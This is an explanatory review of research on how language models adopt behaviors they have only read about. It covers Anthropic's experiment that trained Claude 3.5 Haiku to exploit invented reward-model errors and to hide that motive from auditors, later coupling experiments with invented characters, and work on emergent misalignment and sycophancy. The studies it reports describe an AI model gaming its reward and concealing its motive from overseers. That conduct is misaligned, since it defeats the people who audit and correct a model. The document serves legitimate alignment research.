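In its experiment with chocolate and rhymes, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and tested it on the other five. The researchers wanted a model with a hidden motive for teams of auditors to investigate, so they had little reason to compare different sets of training behaviors, except to check that the result did not depend on one particular set.

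### How the model learned the errors

All the documents describe the same invented world, in which an Oxford study of more than 500 reward models found the 52 errors in December 2024, other researchers soon confirmed them, and late-night television made fun of the chocolate recipes. Another Claude model wrote the documents. Given this background and a fact about one of the errors, it generated suitable document types and ideas for each type, then wrote several documents per idea. Haiku then trained once on all 522,670 documents.

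Anthropic tested what the model had learned with multiple-choice questions, such as which ingredient reward models favor or which of two versions of the same program they would score higher. On average, the model assigned a 90% probability to the right answer, up from 42% before training on the documents.

The model's behavior hardly changed, partly because Anthropic put a special marker before each document. The marker was meant to let the model learn the facts without starting to produce similar documents unprompted, which would have made the auditors' job too easy. When Anthropic left out the marker, the documents alone made the model exploit the errors more often. The finding that the model needed behavior training to change therefore applies to documents with the marker, and may not hold for descriptions of graders in general.

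To produce demonstrations, Anthropic told the document-trained model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan each response in a scratchpad. One plan included a note to write Python variable names in camelCase (joining words with capital letters) because reward models score it higher. Anthropic then deleted the instruction and the plan, leaving only the user's request and the finished program, so the demonstrations showed the behavior without the reason for it.

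Anthropic also discarded every response that another model flagged as one where any of the five errors held out of training could have appeared. One of these errors concerns poems and another concerns Spanish, so the demonstrations should have included no poems or Spanish text, even without the behavior. Of 98,211 responses, 74,177 were left, and 40,901 of these exploited at least one error.

The last stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for exploiting the 47 errors but not the other five. One of the 47 was that reward models supposedly give lower scores to responses that mention reward models' flaws. Anthropic used this error to teach the model to hide its motive.

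The table shows the average adoption rates after each stage, measured on ordinary requests, with margins of error of two to four percentage points.

| Stage | 47 trained behaviors | 5 described-only behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

On average, the demonstrations exploited a trained error in 31% of the cases where it could have appeared, and the model did so in 33% after training. The model exploited the five described-only errors just as often, even though the demonstrations were supposed to contain no examples of them.

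After reinforcement learning, the described-only behaviors were more common than the trained ones. The two columns average different behaviors, so this does not mean that leaving a behavior out of training helps. The 47 trained behaviors include habits specific to Kotlin and Perl, for example, and 100 steps on mostly ordinary requests may have given the model few chances to be rewarded for them. A fairer comparison would measure the same behavior in two models, one trained on it and one that had only read about it.

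Anthropic trained models that would allow this comparison. It repeated the experiment with two other sets of five described-only behaviors. The three sets include twelve different behaviors, each of which was trained in at least one run. For instance, using a color word in Spanish was described-only in two runs and trained in the third. Average adoption of the described-only behaviors rose in all three runs, but Anthropic reports results for individual behaviors only for the first, so it is unclear how much more often the model would have used color words if it had been trained to.

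### Was it the documents?

Anthropic also trained a model on the same demonstrations and rewards without the documents. Its adoption of the five behaviors rose from 17% to 20%, within the margin of error, compared with 45% for the model trained with them. In the runs with the other two sets of five behaviors, adoption without the documents fell.

This is the best evidence that the documents mattered. It also counts against the simpler explanation that the model had just learned to make unrequested additions, since the model without documents was trained on the same additions and should have learned the same thing. However, that model also learned the trained behaviors less well, so some of the difference might come from weaker learning overall. A better comparison would continue training until both models showed the trained behaviors equally often.

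Anthropic discusses two ways training might have encouraged the five behaviors directly. The researchers read some of the demonstrations and found a few that contained one of the five despite the filter. A model trained on the same demonstrations without the documents hardly changed, so these examples cannot explain the result by themselves. But training on the documents may have made it easier for the model to learn from the examples.

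To rule this out, Anthropic skipped the demonstrations and started reinforcement learning right after the documents. It also left out the marker for this run, because with the marker the model exploited the errors too rarely for the rewards to reinforce much. Adoption of the five behaviors still rose. When Anthropic left out the documents as well, the model learned even the rewarded behaviors poorly. The control model in the film-review experiment by Berglund and colleagues had a similar problem, as it never tried the German reviews that would have earned it a bonus.

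Reinforcement learning can also encourage the five behaviors indirectly. For example, a response to a question in Spanish about France might give the country's population in parentheses, which earns a reward, and also mention a color, which does not. The reward makes the whole response more likely, including the color. If responses with one of these habits tend to have the other, the model will learn both. Anthropic did not filter out such responses at this stage.

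Anthropic thinks such a correlation would probably come from a shared tendency to seek high scores from reward models, since most documents described a single error and did little to link any two particular errors. In that case the tendency existed before the reward strengthened it, but the final 45% would overstate how far the behaviors spread without reward.

Correlated rewards cannot explain the 34% adoption rate after the demonstrations, because reinforcement learning had not yet begun. The imperfect filter cannot explain the spread in the run without demonstrations. Each result could still be due to the other flaw, but it is unlikely that two unrelated flaws each produced the same kind of spread.

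Another complication affects what the result means more than whether it is real. The background for the documents says that chatbots learn to exploit reward models' errors, and some documents give examples, such as coding assistants that suggest camelCase. The training text therefore described other AI systems doing these things, as well as what graders prefer. The model may have inferred that it was the kind of system the documents describe, without working out that a system seeking a high score would also add rhymes.

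### Errors the model had never read about

If the model had only learned to imitate the 52 behaviors in the documents, reading about a new one should not change its answers. Anthropic tested this by putting several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a newly discovered error, and asking the model a question about a different article. The test covered 14 such errors, including a preference for the word "riveting", references to Harry Potter and avoidance of bulleted lists.

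A model might copy any preference it has just read about, so Anthropic also attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and people learning English. The score was

score = rate if reward models have the preference − average rate if one of the other four groups has it

The score was near zero for the original model and after document training, but rose during behavior training. Sheshadri and colleagues report a total increase of 11 percentage points. The increase suggests that the model's disposition extended beyond the list, just as someone who learns that many mammals have a property may expect it in an unfamiliar one.

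The score also rose for the models trained without documents, though by less on average. Anthropic doesn't know why, since those models had never read about the invented errors and their demonstrations did not mention graders. Anthropic suggests the rise may be connected to the general decline in the quality of the models' answers, but this would not explain why they followed reward models more than mathematicians. So some of the increase in the main model's score may be unrelated to what it had read.

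### Nearly every behavior had a relative in training

The 52 behaviors may have more in common than the supposed preferences of reward models, which Anthropic considers their only link. Fifteen are coding habits, each for a different computer language, and nine concern responses in a particular human language. Four others involve inserting a fact, such as the atomic number of any chemical element the response mentions. About a dozen require leaving something out.

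The table pairs each of the five described-only behaviors in the main run with a trained behavior that seems similar.

| Described-only behavior | Similar trained behavior |
|---|---|
| Urging users to call 911 if they have seen a crime, in discussions of law | Urging users to vote, in discussions of politics |
| Leaving out climate change, in discussions of the environment | Leaving out advice to see a doctor, in answers about health |
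| Complimenting the user, in Chinese | Asking the user for a tip, in German |
| Using a color word, in Spanish | Using many exclamation points, in Portuguese |
| Adding a rhymed comment, after a poem | Recommending similar movies, after mentioning one |

The behaviors in the first pair are closely related. A model that urges people to vote whenever politics comes up could start urging them to call 911 whenever the law comes up without inferring much about graders. The rhymed comment has the weakest counterpart among the trained behaviors, but several of them also involve adding a remark at the end.

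The other two runs have the same problem. In one, Anthropic held back a habit in Swift, a programming language, but still trained the model on 14 other coding habits. In the other, it held back a habit in SQL and behaviors tied to German, Portuguese and Japanese, but still trained the model on 14 other coding habits and behaviors tied to six other human languages. Anthropic did not hold back an entire group, such as all the coding habits, in any run. Doing so would have shown much more clearly whether the model adopts a behavior only when it is trained on a similar one.

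The model without documents was trained on the same related behaviors and barely changed, so similarity alone was not enough, at least in that run, where learning was weaker. Similarity may still have mattered once the documents had listed all 52 behaviors together. Similarly, someone may need to know that robins and sparrows are both birds before their resemblance suggests much about whether they share a new property.

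The experiment can't test the effect of diversity, because the training included almost the whole list. In the similarity-coverage model, each trained behavior has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the 47 alone bring coverage to at least

47 / 52 ≈ 0.90

even if the other five resemble nothing in training. Coverage can't exceed 1, so no choice of 47 behaviors could change it by more than 0.1. If similarity and coverage have equal weight, that would change the predicted strength for any one behavior by less than 0.05.

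Coverage would depend much more on which behaviors Anthropic chose if it trained on only five of the 52. Suppose similarity is 0.8 between two coding habits or between two behaviors tied to human languages, and 0.2 between all other pairs. Training on five coding habits gives coverage of 0.39. Training on one coding habit, one language-related behavior and three behaviors from the rest of the list gives 0.53. With 47 trained behaviors, the same similarities give coverage between 0.92 and 0.98, whichever ones Anthropic chooses.

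The effect of typicality is just as hard to study here. Any set of 47 will include nearly all the typical behaviors and nearly all the odd ones, so the experiment can't show whether training on typical or odd behaviors generalizes further. The experiment is more like telling someone that a property holds for 47 of 52 bird species and asking about the other five.

On the Bayesian account, the striking thing is that the model generalized beyond the 47 at all. Compare the hypothesis that the model shows only those 47 behaviors with the hypothesis that it shows all 52. If each trained behavior counts as one randomly drawn example, the size principle favors the narrower hypothesis by a factor of

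(52 / 47)⁴⁷ ≈ 116

But the narrower hypothesis is also very arbitrary, because nothing in the documents distinguishes those 47 behaviors from the other five. A learner could easily start out considering it more than 116 times less plausible than the broader one and so still expect all 52, as long as it didn't count each of the 40,901 demonstrations as a separate example.

The filter may have helped here because it removed ordinary poems. On the persona account, those poems would be evidence against a character who adds rhymes. The demonstrations therefore contained few cases in which the model could have shown one of the five behaviors but did not.

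### Similarity, starting rate or ease

Anthropic charts the five behaviors separately for the main model and for the one without documents, but does not discuss why some might spread more than others. The average rate across the five rose by 28 percentage points, or 140 points in total. No single rate can rise by more than 100 points, so at least two of the behaviors must have increased.

If similarity to the trained behaviors determined adoption, urging users to call 911 should have increased most and the rhymed comment least. Each behavior's starting rate could also matter. Many ordinary responses in Spanish mention a color by chance, but few discussions of contract law end with advice to call 911. A behavior that is already common gives reinforcement learning more instances to reward, but it also has less room to increase.

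The behaviors also differ in difficulty. Mentioning a color takes one word and leaving out climate change requires no added text, while a rhymed comment requires the model to write more verse on a new subject. If color words came first and rhymes last, similarity, starting rate and ease could all help explain the order. Five behaviors are too few to separate these explanations, especially because another model has to judge whether each response shows the behavior. A response about recycling might leave out climate change because of the supposed preference or simply because the topic didn't require mentioning it.

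Anthropic gave the auditors the rhyming behavior as a puzzle and told them that the model often ended poems this way, although they might have to ask again once or twice to get a clear example. So the behavior that seems hardest and least similar to the others was still fairly common. But Anthropic may have chosen it because it was easy to reproduce, in which case it would be a poor guide to the other four.

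The two sample poems also show how hard it can be to measure a starting rate. The poem about cats says that the rhyme is ending and then mentions puzzles and poetry apps, which few people would expect in such a poem. The poem about the Spanish Civil War ends with a reflection on its own story. Many ordinary poems end that way, and a judge might count some of them as showing the behavior.

Forgetting is probably not the main obstacle, because the finished model could describe the invented Oxford study and list all 52 errors when asked. It still exploited the described-only errors, on average, in less than half of the cases where it could have.

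### A second model

The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents without the marker. They trained on 46 of the behaviors and held back five, with concealment of the motive as a separate stage. They then tested the five held-back behaviors and five of the trained ones, using 100 requests for each. They chose requests where the behavior would be clearly inappropriate, such as a request for a hummus or martini recipe to test for adding chocolate.

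Training on preferences between two responses, using a method called direct preference optimization, increased both the trained behaviors and those that were only described. Training on demonstrations, as in Anthropic's experiment, increased the trained behaviors but made those that were only described less common than they had been after training on the documents alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues think imperfect filtering might explain the difference. Suppose a few ordinary poems get past the filter. A model that trains on them as demonstrations learns to write poems without a rhymed comment, even though it has read that graders like one. Preference training depends only on the difference

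log P(response with more errors) − log P(response with fewer errors)

If neither poem has a rhymed comment, the model learns little about rhymed comments, because the poems don't differ in that respect. The responses differ in that only one exploits errors.

They report no test of this explanation, which also has to account for why demonstrations did work for Haiku. Perhaps Anthropic's filter let fewer ordinary poems through. The documents may also have affected Llama more because they had no marker, so the demonstrations would have had more to undo. If the explanation is right, a few ordinary responses could determine whether a described behavior spreads, regardless of which other behaviors the developer trains. The explanation would also fit the persona account.

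Llama showed less interest in new errors mentioned only in the prompt. Its tendency to follow reward models over other groups increased slightly, but the margins of error largely overlapped. Llama may therefore have adopted listed behaviors that were only described, without acquiring as broad a disposition as Haiku.

### One feature for several behaviors

The researchers also looked for a common cause inside the Llama model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components called features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The autoencoder came from the original Llama, before any training on the invented errors. The researchers examined the 20 features most active on the marker that opens the model's turn.

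One of them, number 30277, was active when the model quoted a country's population, used unnecessary decimals, recommended movies, encouraged people to vote, or arranged a comparison into two lists. It was also active where the documents mentioned the Oxford study and where they described the individual errors. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had connected these very different behaviors to what it had read about reward models.

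The evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that the same feature produces the behaviors that were only described, because all five behaviors they mention are on Anthropic's list of trained ones. They also did not report suppressing the feature. A stronger test would suppress it and check whether the rhymed comments became less common while the model could still write a poem. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about AI, which might be why it responds to both atomic numbers and reward models.

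The features Anthropic extracted from Haiku give some independent support. Features related to the documents about reward models were active when the model processed a recipe with chocolate, although reward models did not appear in the recipe. This connects the documents to a trained behavior, but again not to one that was only described.

### What later studies found in the Llama model

Other researchers have used the trained Llama model to test ways of discovering what a model has learned. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with the original Llama on unrelated text and looked for words that the trained model had become more likely to use next. The words with the largest and most frequent increases included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "decimal", and the full list pointed to at least a third of the 52 errors.

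Two of the behaviors that were described but not trained also left traces. "Poetry" was on the list, and words for colors also appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. The second result is more interesting because the supposed error rewards color words, while the word "poetry" only indicates when a rhymed comment would be appropriate.

But training on the documents alone might also make a model more likely to use Spanish color words. Kocher and colleagues compared the finished model with the original, so they could not separate the effect of the documents from that of behavior training. Comparing the finished model with a version trained only on the documents would show whether training on other behaviors makes these words more likely.

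Researchers can also ask the model for its reasons. Before Anthropic taught Haiku to hide its motive, the model mentioned reward models' errors in 23% of its answers when asked why it sometimes used camelCase. But the documents contain that explanation, so Haiku might have repeated what it had read without knowing why it used camelCase. *Did you lie? (2026)* asked the Llama model 22 yes-or-no questions about its training and objectives and concluded that the model's reports about itself may be unreliable.

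In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama model further to add a second personality that reviews the model's responses. Its reviews often linked a response to a particular invented error, such as the preference for population figures. The added training included no examples of the invented errors, so this knowledge must already have been in the model. But the reviewer could recognize a listed error without knowing what caused the response, so the reviews do not establish that a wish to please graders produced the rhymes.

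## Training on one of two behaviors described together

Nearly every behavior that Anthropic left out of training resembled one it trained, so similarity could have helped the behaviors spread. Hahm and colleagues ran a simpler experiment, using documents that describe only two behaviors, which may be otherwise unrelated, and training the model on one of the behaviors. If the model also adopts the other, they call the relationship between the two a behavioral coupling.

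### Owls and acacias

They invented three characters with two behaviors each.

| Character | Trained behavior | Described-only behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Naming the owl as its favorite animal | Naming the acacia as its favorite tree |
| Quanquer, an alien | Naming quantum mechanics and quantum computing as its main research interests | Saying that its ultimate goal is to conquer humanity |
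| Ducky | Explaining science like a friendly rubber duck | Urging users to give up human friends and rely on it instead |

For each character, a Gemini model wrote 1,000 documents in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues combined these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on the mix, using a separate copy of each model for each character. They then trained each copy on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behavior. For Acaciawl, the questions were about the model's favorite animal, and the answer was the owl.

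To test for the second behavior, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of ten new questions, such as what the model's favorite tree was. The second behavior never appeared after training on the documents alone or after behavior training alone. After both kinds of training, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and character. Judge models from three companies gave nearly the same range. The researchers report how much the answers varied, but not how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

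The rate of 0% after the documents alone is less surprising because the instructions for the documents about Acaciawl and Quanquer included the claim that general AI assistants lack these preferences and interests. A model that identifies itself as an ordinary assistant would then probably not imitate either character until training gave it one of that character's traits.

### Eagles and cats

Training the model to name any favorite animal might also make it name acacias. To check this, Hahm and colleagues started with the Qwen models already trained on the documents and trained them further on different answers to the same kinds of question.

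| Described behavior | Trained instead | Adoption of the second behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring eagles | 9% |
| | Preferring cats | 0% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Interest in chemistry | 10% |
| | Interest in artificial intelligence | 0% |
| Talking like a rubber duck | Talking like Mickey Mouse | 4% |
| | Talking like a classroom teacher | 0% |

Training Qwen on the described behavior itself had led to rates of 49% to 93%. Similarity between the trained behavior and the adopted one can't explain this difference, because eagles and owls are about equally unlike acacias.

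The eagle did slightly better than the cat, and Mickey Mouse slightly better than the teacher, but these differences are too small to be reliable evidence that resembling the described behavior helped. Each rate comes from one fine-tuned model answering ten questions, and the eagle's rate had a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points across repetitions.

The owl experiment also has a confound. According to the instructions for the Acaciawl documents, anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. The researchers thus partly wrote the selectivity into the documents, and a model trained to prefer cats that then avoids acacias may just be acting on what it has read. This rule applies equally to eagles, so it could also have hidden an effect of the eagle's similarity to the owl.

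The rule may have mattered less than its wording suggests, since Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations. The other two characters, Quanquer and Ducky, have no such explicit rule. But Quanquer believes that quantum mechanics and quantum computing are the only way to conquer humanity, which might discourage a model that prefers chemistry from adopting the same goal. Ducky's description has nothing comparable, so it provides the best evidence that the coupling is selective.

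### Why training on friendships did not produce a duck

Hahm and colleagues also trained Qwen on the other behavior in each pair. Training on acacias led the model to name owls in 100% of its answers, and training on the goal of conquering humanity led it to express the interest in quantum mechanics in 97%. But training the model to discourage friendships never made it talk like a rubber duck.

They suspect that the training answers worked against the duck's voice. These answers, which discouraged friendships, were written in ordinary prose, so they may have taught the model to write that way. The model would have no reason to mention owls in an answer about trees, but it could have given any answer in the voice of a duck. On the persona account, a thousand answers in another voice would be strong evidence that the chatbot is not Ducky. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a similar explanation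 for why training on demonstrations made described-only behaviors less common in Llama.

The same problem might explain a result that surprised Baines and colleagues. They invented a programming language called Python 4, whose oddities include a double semicolon at the end of every line and a third truth value, "Perhaps". They trained models on documents about the language, then on solutions that demonstrated four of its rules. During this second stage, models of every size they tested began to follow the other four rules less often. If the solutions didn't apply those rules where they were relevant, training on them would have taught the models to ignore the rules. Training on one behavior may therefore lead a model to adopt another more easily if the two arise in response to different requests.

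### From owls to Gumi

In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents per character that described the second behavior together with a third but did not name the character. They then trained Qwen on the first behavior, as before, and tested it for the third.

| Trained behavior | Linking behavior | Third behavior | Adoption of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacias | Naming Gumi, in South Korea, as its favorite city | 100% |
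| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | Wanting a Dyson sphere, a structure that encloses a star, around Polaris | 71% |
| Talking like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | Recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates | 64% |

The third behavior never appeared after training on the documents alone or after behavior training alone. The researchers also had a model check all 8,098 documents, including the ordinary web text, and found none that attributed the first and third behaviors to the same character.

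Similarity between behaviors does not predict this result, because owls have little in common with Gumi, a Korean city. Even if each set of documents gives its two behaviors a shared feature, owls and Gumi still share none, so Sloman's model predicts no more spread to Gumi than to any other city. The relevance theory of Medin and colleagues fits the result better, because under it people can extend a property from grain to hawks by thinking of the mice that eat grain and are eaten by hawks.

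The model may have learned two associations, one from owls to acacias and the other from acacias to Gumi. Or it may have combined the documents into a picture of one character who likes all three. If it names Gumi only when it also prefers acacias, and owls matter only because they lead to acacias, then

P(Gumi | owls) = P(acacias | owls) × P(Gumi | acacias)

For example, links of 80% and 90% would give a combined rate of 72%. Gumi could then never be more common than acacias. The observed 100% is higher than any rate for a second behavior in the first experiment, which might support the single-character explanation. But those rates come from models trained on different documents, and naming a city may be easier.

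Another explanation may be that training on owls teaches the model to name favorites, and Gumi is the only city it has repeatedly read about as someone's favorite. Two controls could rule this out. One would give a model both sets of documents and train it to prefer cats. The other would give it only the second set and train it to prefer owls. The paper reports neither control. This explanation is less plausible for Ducky, whose training answers explain science and express no preferences.

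An older experiment makes the chaining more surprising. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether Llama 3 8B could combine two facts without writing out its reasoning. For example, to say where a singer's husband was born, the model would have to combine the husband's name with that person's birthplace. The model failed completely if it learned the facts from separate documents, but sometimes succeeded if they appeared in the same document or in the prompt.

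The chain worked even though Qwen also answered without written reasoning, possibly because the model did not have to make both steps while answering. Training on a thousand examples about owls could already have strengthened its preference for acacias, and with it the preference for Gumi, before anyone asked about cities.

Hahm and colleagues also blocked the second behavior. Before training the model on the first behavior, they trained it to give lower probability to answers that showed the second. The model still learned the first, at rates of 98% to 100%, but the second no longer appeared for any character. They did not try this with the chains. If blocking acacias also blocked Gumi, that would be evidence for two separate associations, while a continued preference for Gumi would be evidence for a single character.

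### Whose habits the model adopts

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides more direct evidence that resemblance to a character matters. It trained Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 stories about people who ask for help. The helper is polite and helpful in half of the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, one kind of helper starts talking about bees and the other about crows.

After this training, the chatbot adopted the helpful characters' animal in about 50% of ordinary conversations and the dismissive characters' animal in about 10%. The researchers repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, so the difference can't come from bees being easier to learn or more closely related to helpfulness. When they instructed the chatbot to be dismissive, it mostly adopted the dismissive characters' animal.

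They also varied how many of a character's features the chatbot shared. In another set of stories, one kind of helper was sarcastic, ended replies in French and used lists, and it also had an unrelated habit. The chatbot generally showed that habit more often when its instructions gave it more of the other features. By analogy, training on several of a character's behaviors might bring out the remaining ones more often than training on one, but this test varied the instructions, not the training.

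The chatbot needed no further training to adopt the helpful characters' habit, presumably because it was already helpful. It did not already favor owls, so Hahm and colleagues had to use behavior training to make it resemble Acaciawl.

However, it can be hard to judge how closely a helper resembles the model, because few people would think to compare traits such as the helper's university. In another experiment, the stories differed only in that university, which appeared on objects such as mugs and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the habit of the other helpers in 21.7%.

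*Story Imprinting* points out that these results also complicate the persona selection model. A story about two people gives no direct evidence of what the chatbot is like, and no character familiar from pretraining is likely to respond to a prohibition by talking about bees. The paper suggests that training links a behavior to an internal state, and that the behavior then appears whenever the model is in a similar state. On this view, explanations based on characters and on learned associations can be compatible, because the model can learn to associate a kind of character with a habit.

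### Bringing out the second behavior without training

If the documents have already linked two behaviors, behavior training may be only one way to use the link. Hahm and colleagues prompted Qwen models trained on the documents to show the first behavior, for instance by saying that they strongly preferred owls. The second behavior appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky, and never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents. Rates for individual prompts ranged from 21% to 73%, depending on the exact wording. These prompts elicited the second behavior by supplying one of the character's habits, whereas the prompt in the Pangolin experiments supplied a character's name.

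Prompts do not activate every kind of coupling. The LessWrong post *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms* describes a more direct way to couple two behaviors. Its author first trained a small add-on that made a model write in capitals. The author then froze the add-on and trained the underlying model to love owls when the add-on was attached and to respond normally when it was detached. The love of owls later reappeared when the author trained a new add-on for capitals or showed the model examples of capitalized text, but not when a prompt told the model to write in capitals. Hahm and colleagues' documents describe the first behavior in words, which may be why a prompt that also describes it can bring out the second.

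The same method also linked owls to bad financial advice, and training on such advice can make a model broadly malicious. Training a new add-on with this advice then brought out the love of owls in 91.7% of answers. Training on two other datasets that also cause broad malice did so in 64.2% and 74.2%. These substitutes worked much better than eagles did as a substitute for owls, probably because all three datasets bring out the same malicious character, while a fondness for eagles doesn't suggest that the model is Acaciawl.

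Hahm and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it responds. They took the model's average activity when prompted to prefer owls and subtracted its average activity when prompted to give contrasting answers. Adding the resulting vector to one layer also led the model to favor acacias.

The owl vector might simply contain part of the acacia vector. To test this, the researchers removed the overlap:

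new owl vector = v − ((v · u) / (u · u)) × u

where v is the original owl vector and u is the acacia vector. The result is perpendicular to u, so adding it does not directly move the model in the measured acacia direction.

| Highest adoption of the second behavior | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Overlap removed | 70% | 80% | 60% |

These are the best results from a search over 32 layers and several strengths, with only ten answers per setting, so they probably overstate the typical effect. But a search in the model without documents found no setting that brought out the second behavior, so trying many settings doesn't explain the result.

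It is less clear what the owl vector represents. The researchers extracted it from the model that had read about Acaciawl, so it might represent the whole character rather than only a preference for owls. They extracted a new vector for the model that had not read the documents. Adding that vector to the model that had read them would test whether a simple preference for owls is enough.

### Fine-tuning as an added vector

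Steering and behavior training may have similar effects because they sometimes work in nearly the same way. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. They confined the add-on to one layer, so that

new output = old output + add-on(text)

The add-on's contribution could differ for every text. The researchers measured it at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all of the 40 contributions lay along the same line, so a single vector v could roughly stand in for the add-on:

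new output ≈ old output + v

Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly, without an add-on, worked as well or better on most tasks. When they trained a model to choose safe options over risky ones, the words most closely aligned with the vector included "cautious" and several words for reducing something. A general push toward caution would also affect answers to other kinds of questions.

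Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to two more tasks, writing insecure code and tricking a user into saying a particular word. They measured how often a fine-tuned model correctly described its new behavior. For insecure code, the model did so 85% of the time with the add-on and 76% of the time with a single vector extracted from it. The vectors for insecure code and for risky choices were nearly perpendicular, and neither worked well for the other task. So there seems to be no general vector for acting as trained that would also bring out other behaviors.

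For Acaciawl, this explanation would mean that behavior training pushes the model toward a fondness for owls, and the documents determine what else comes with that fondness. This would explain why the documents alone have no visible effect, and why a prompt or a steering vector can replace the training. The explanation fits whether the model has learned a character or an association, since the vector could represent either Acaciawl or just owls.

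Nobody has shown that behavior training works this way in the coupling experiments. None of the tasks that Wang and colleagues studied involves training on descriptions of behaviors, and for some of them, repeated training runs produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. But the idea can be tested. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity that simple tools can detect. Hahm and colleagues also used LoRA for behavior training, so they could measure the add-on's average contribution after training on owls and check whether adding that average to the document-trained model is enough to produce the acacia behavior.

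## How spread depends on the two domains and on the disposition

The experiments with owls and acacias covered only a few pairs of behaviors, so it is hard to tell why one behavior spreads further than another. Other researchers have compared many more pairs without using documents. They train a model to show a disposition in one domain, such as giving dangerous advice about medicine, and measure how often it shows the same disposition in another, such as home repairs. The trained domain corresponds to the premise, the other domain to the conclusion, and the disposition to the property.

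Much of this work follows from a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, a term that now covers any case in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones.

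### Predicting one domain from another

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compares two dispositions, giving unsafe advice and sycophancy, in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For unsafe advice, the researchers trained models on unsafe answers about either medicine or extreme sports and tested them on both subjects, as well as on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, they trained models on legal or medical questions and also tested them on finance, security and sports.

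They trained the models many times with different settings, especially different learning rates, so some runs taught the disposition thoroughly and others hardly at all. For each pair of domains, the results lie close to the line

probit(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the trained domain)

The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose α is −0.3, β is 0.6, and training raises the rate of unsafe answers about medicine to 84%. The predicted probit for home repairs is then −0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.3, or a rate of 62%. If weaker training raises the rate for medicine only to 50%, the predicted rate for home repairs is 38%.

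When the researchers pooled all five models, the line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs in their main analysis. They then fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. R² compares the errors with how much the rates vary, so it was probably higher for sycophancy because those rates varied more.

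Because of this line, a fair comparison of two training sets, such as chocolate omelettes and chocolate cakes, needs models that show the trained behavior equally often.

### From medicine to extreme sports and back

The slope β, which measures how strongly the other domain responds to changes in the trained one, differs between pairs of domains. For the model OLMo-3-7B, it was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports but only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine. Suppose that 2% of answers are unsafe in both domains at first, and that training raises the rate in the trained domain to 98%. The rate in the other domain would then rise to 91% with a slope of 0.82, but only to 8% with a slope of 0.16.

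This resembles the asymmetry that psychologists looked for with mice and bats, if medicine is a more typical subject for advice than extreme sports. But the persona account offers another explanation. One training answer about sports tells a beginner to practice skateboarding tricks on stairs without protective gear. A thrill-seeker might say that and still send someone with chest pain to a hospital. One medical answer tells a heavy methamphetamine user that quitting requires no professional support. It is harder to imagine a character who would say this but give careful advice about skateboarding.

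OLMo's answers about cooking also changed little after training on sports, so training on sports may have little effect on this model's answers in any other domain. OLMo was the exception, as the other four models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66 from sports to medicine. Training on sports can also spread about as much as training on medicine. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on sports gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27.3% of the time, and one fine-tuned on medicine did so 26.8%.

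### Why sycophancy spreads almost completely

After training on legal or medical questions, models were about as sycophantic in the other domains as in the trained one. The researchers think that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice. People also generalize some properties more readily than others. For example, they generalize the conductivity of floridium more readily than obesity. A model may have learned from human writing that people who flatter others do so on every subject.

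The parallel with the experiment on hawks, in which the better premise depended on the property, is weaker because one disposition here spreads more than the other in general. To find a reversal like the one with hawks, researchers would need two dispositions that spread best to different domains.

The wording of the questions may also explain part of the difference. Questions that lead to unsafe advice have no fixed form, but in the paper's examples of sycophancy, users give their name and then state a mistaken belief, whether the subject is law or medicine. A model could learn to agree with any message that begins this way, which would look like complete generalization across subjects.

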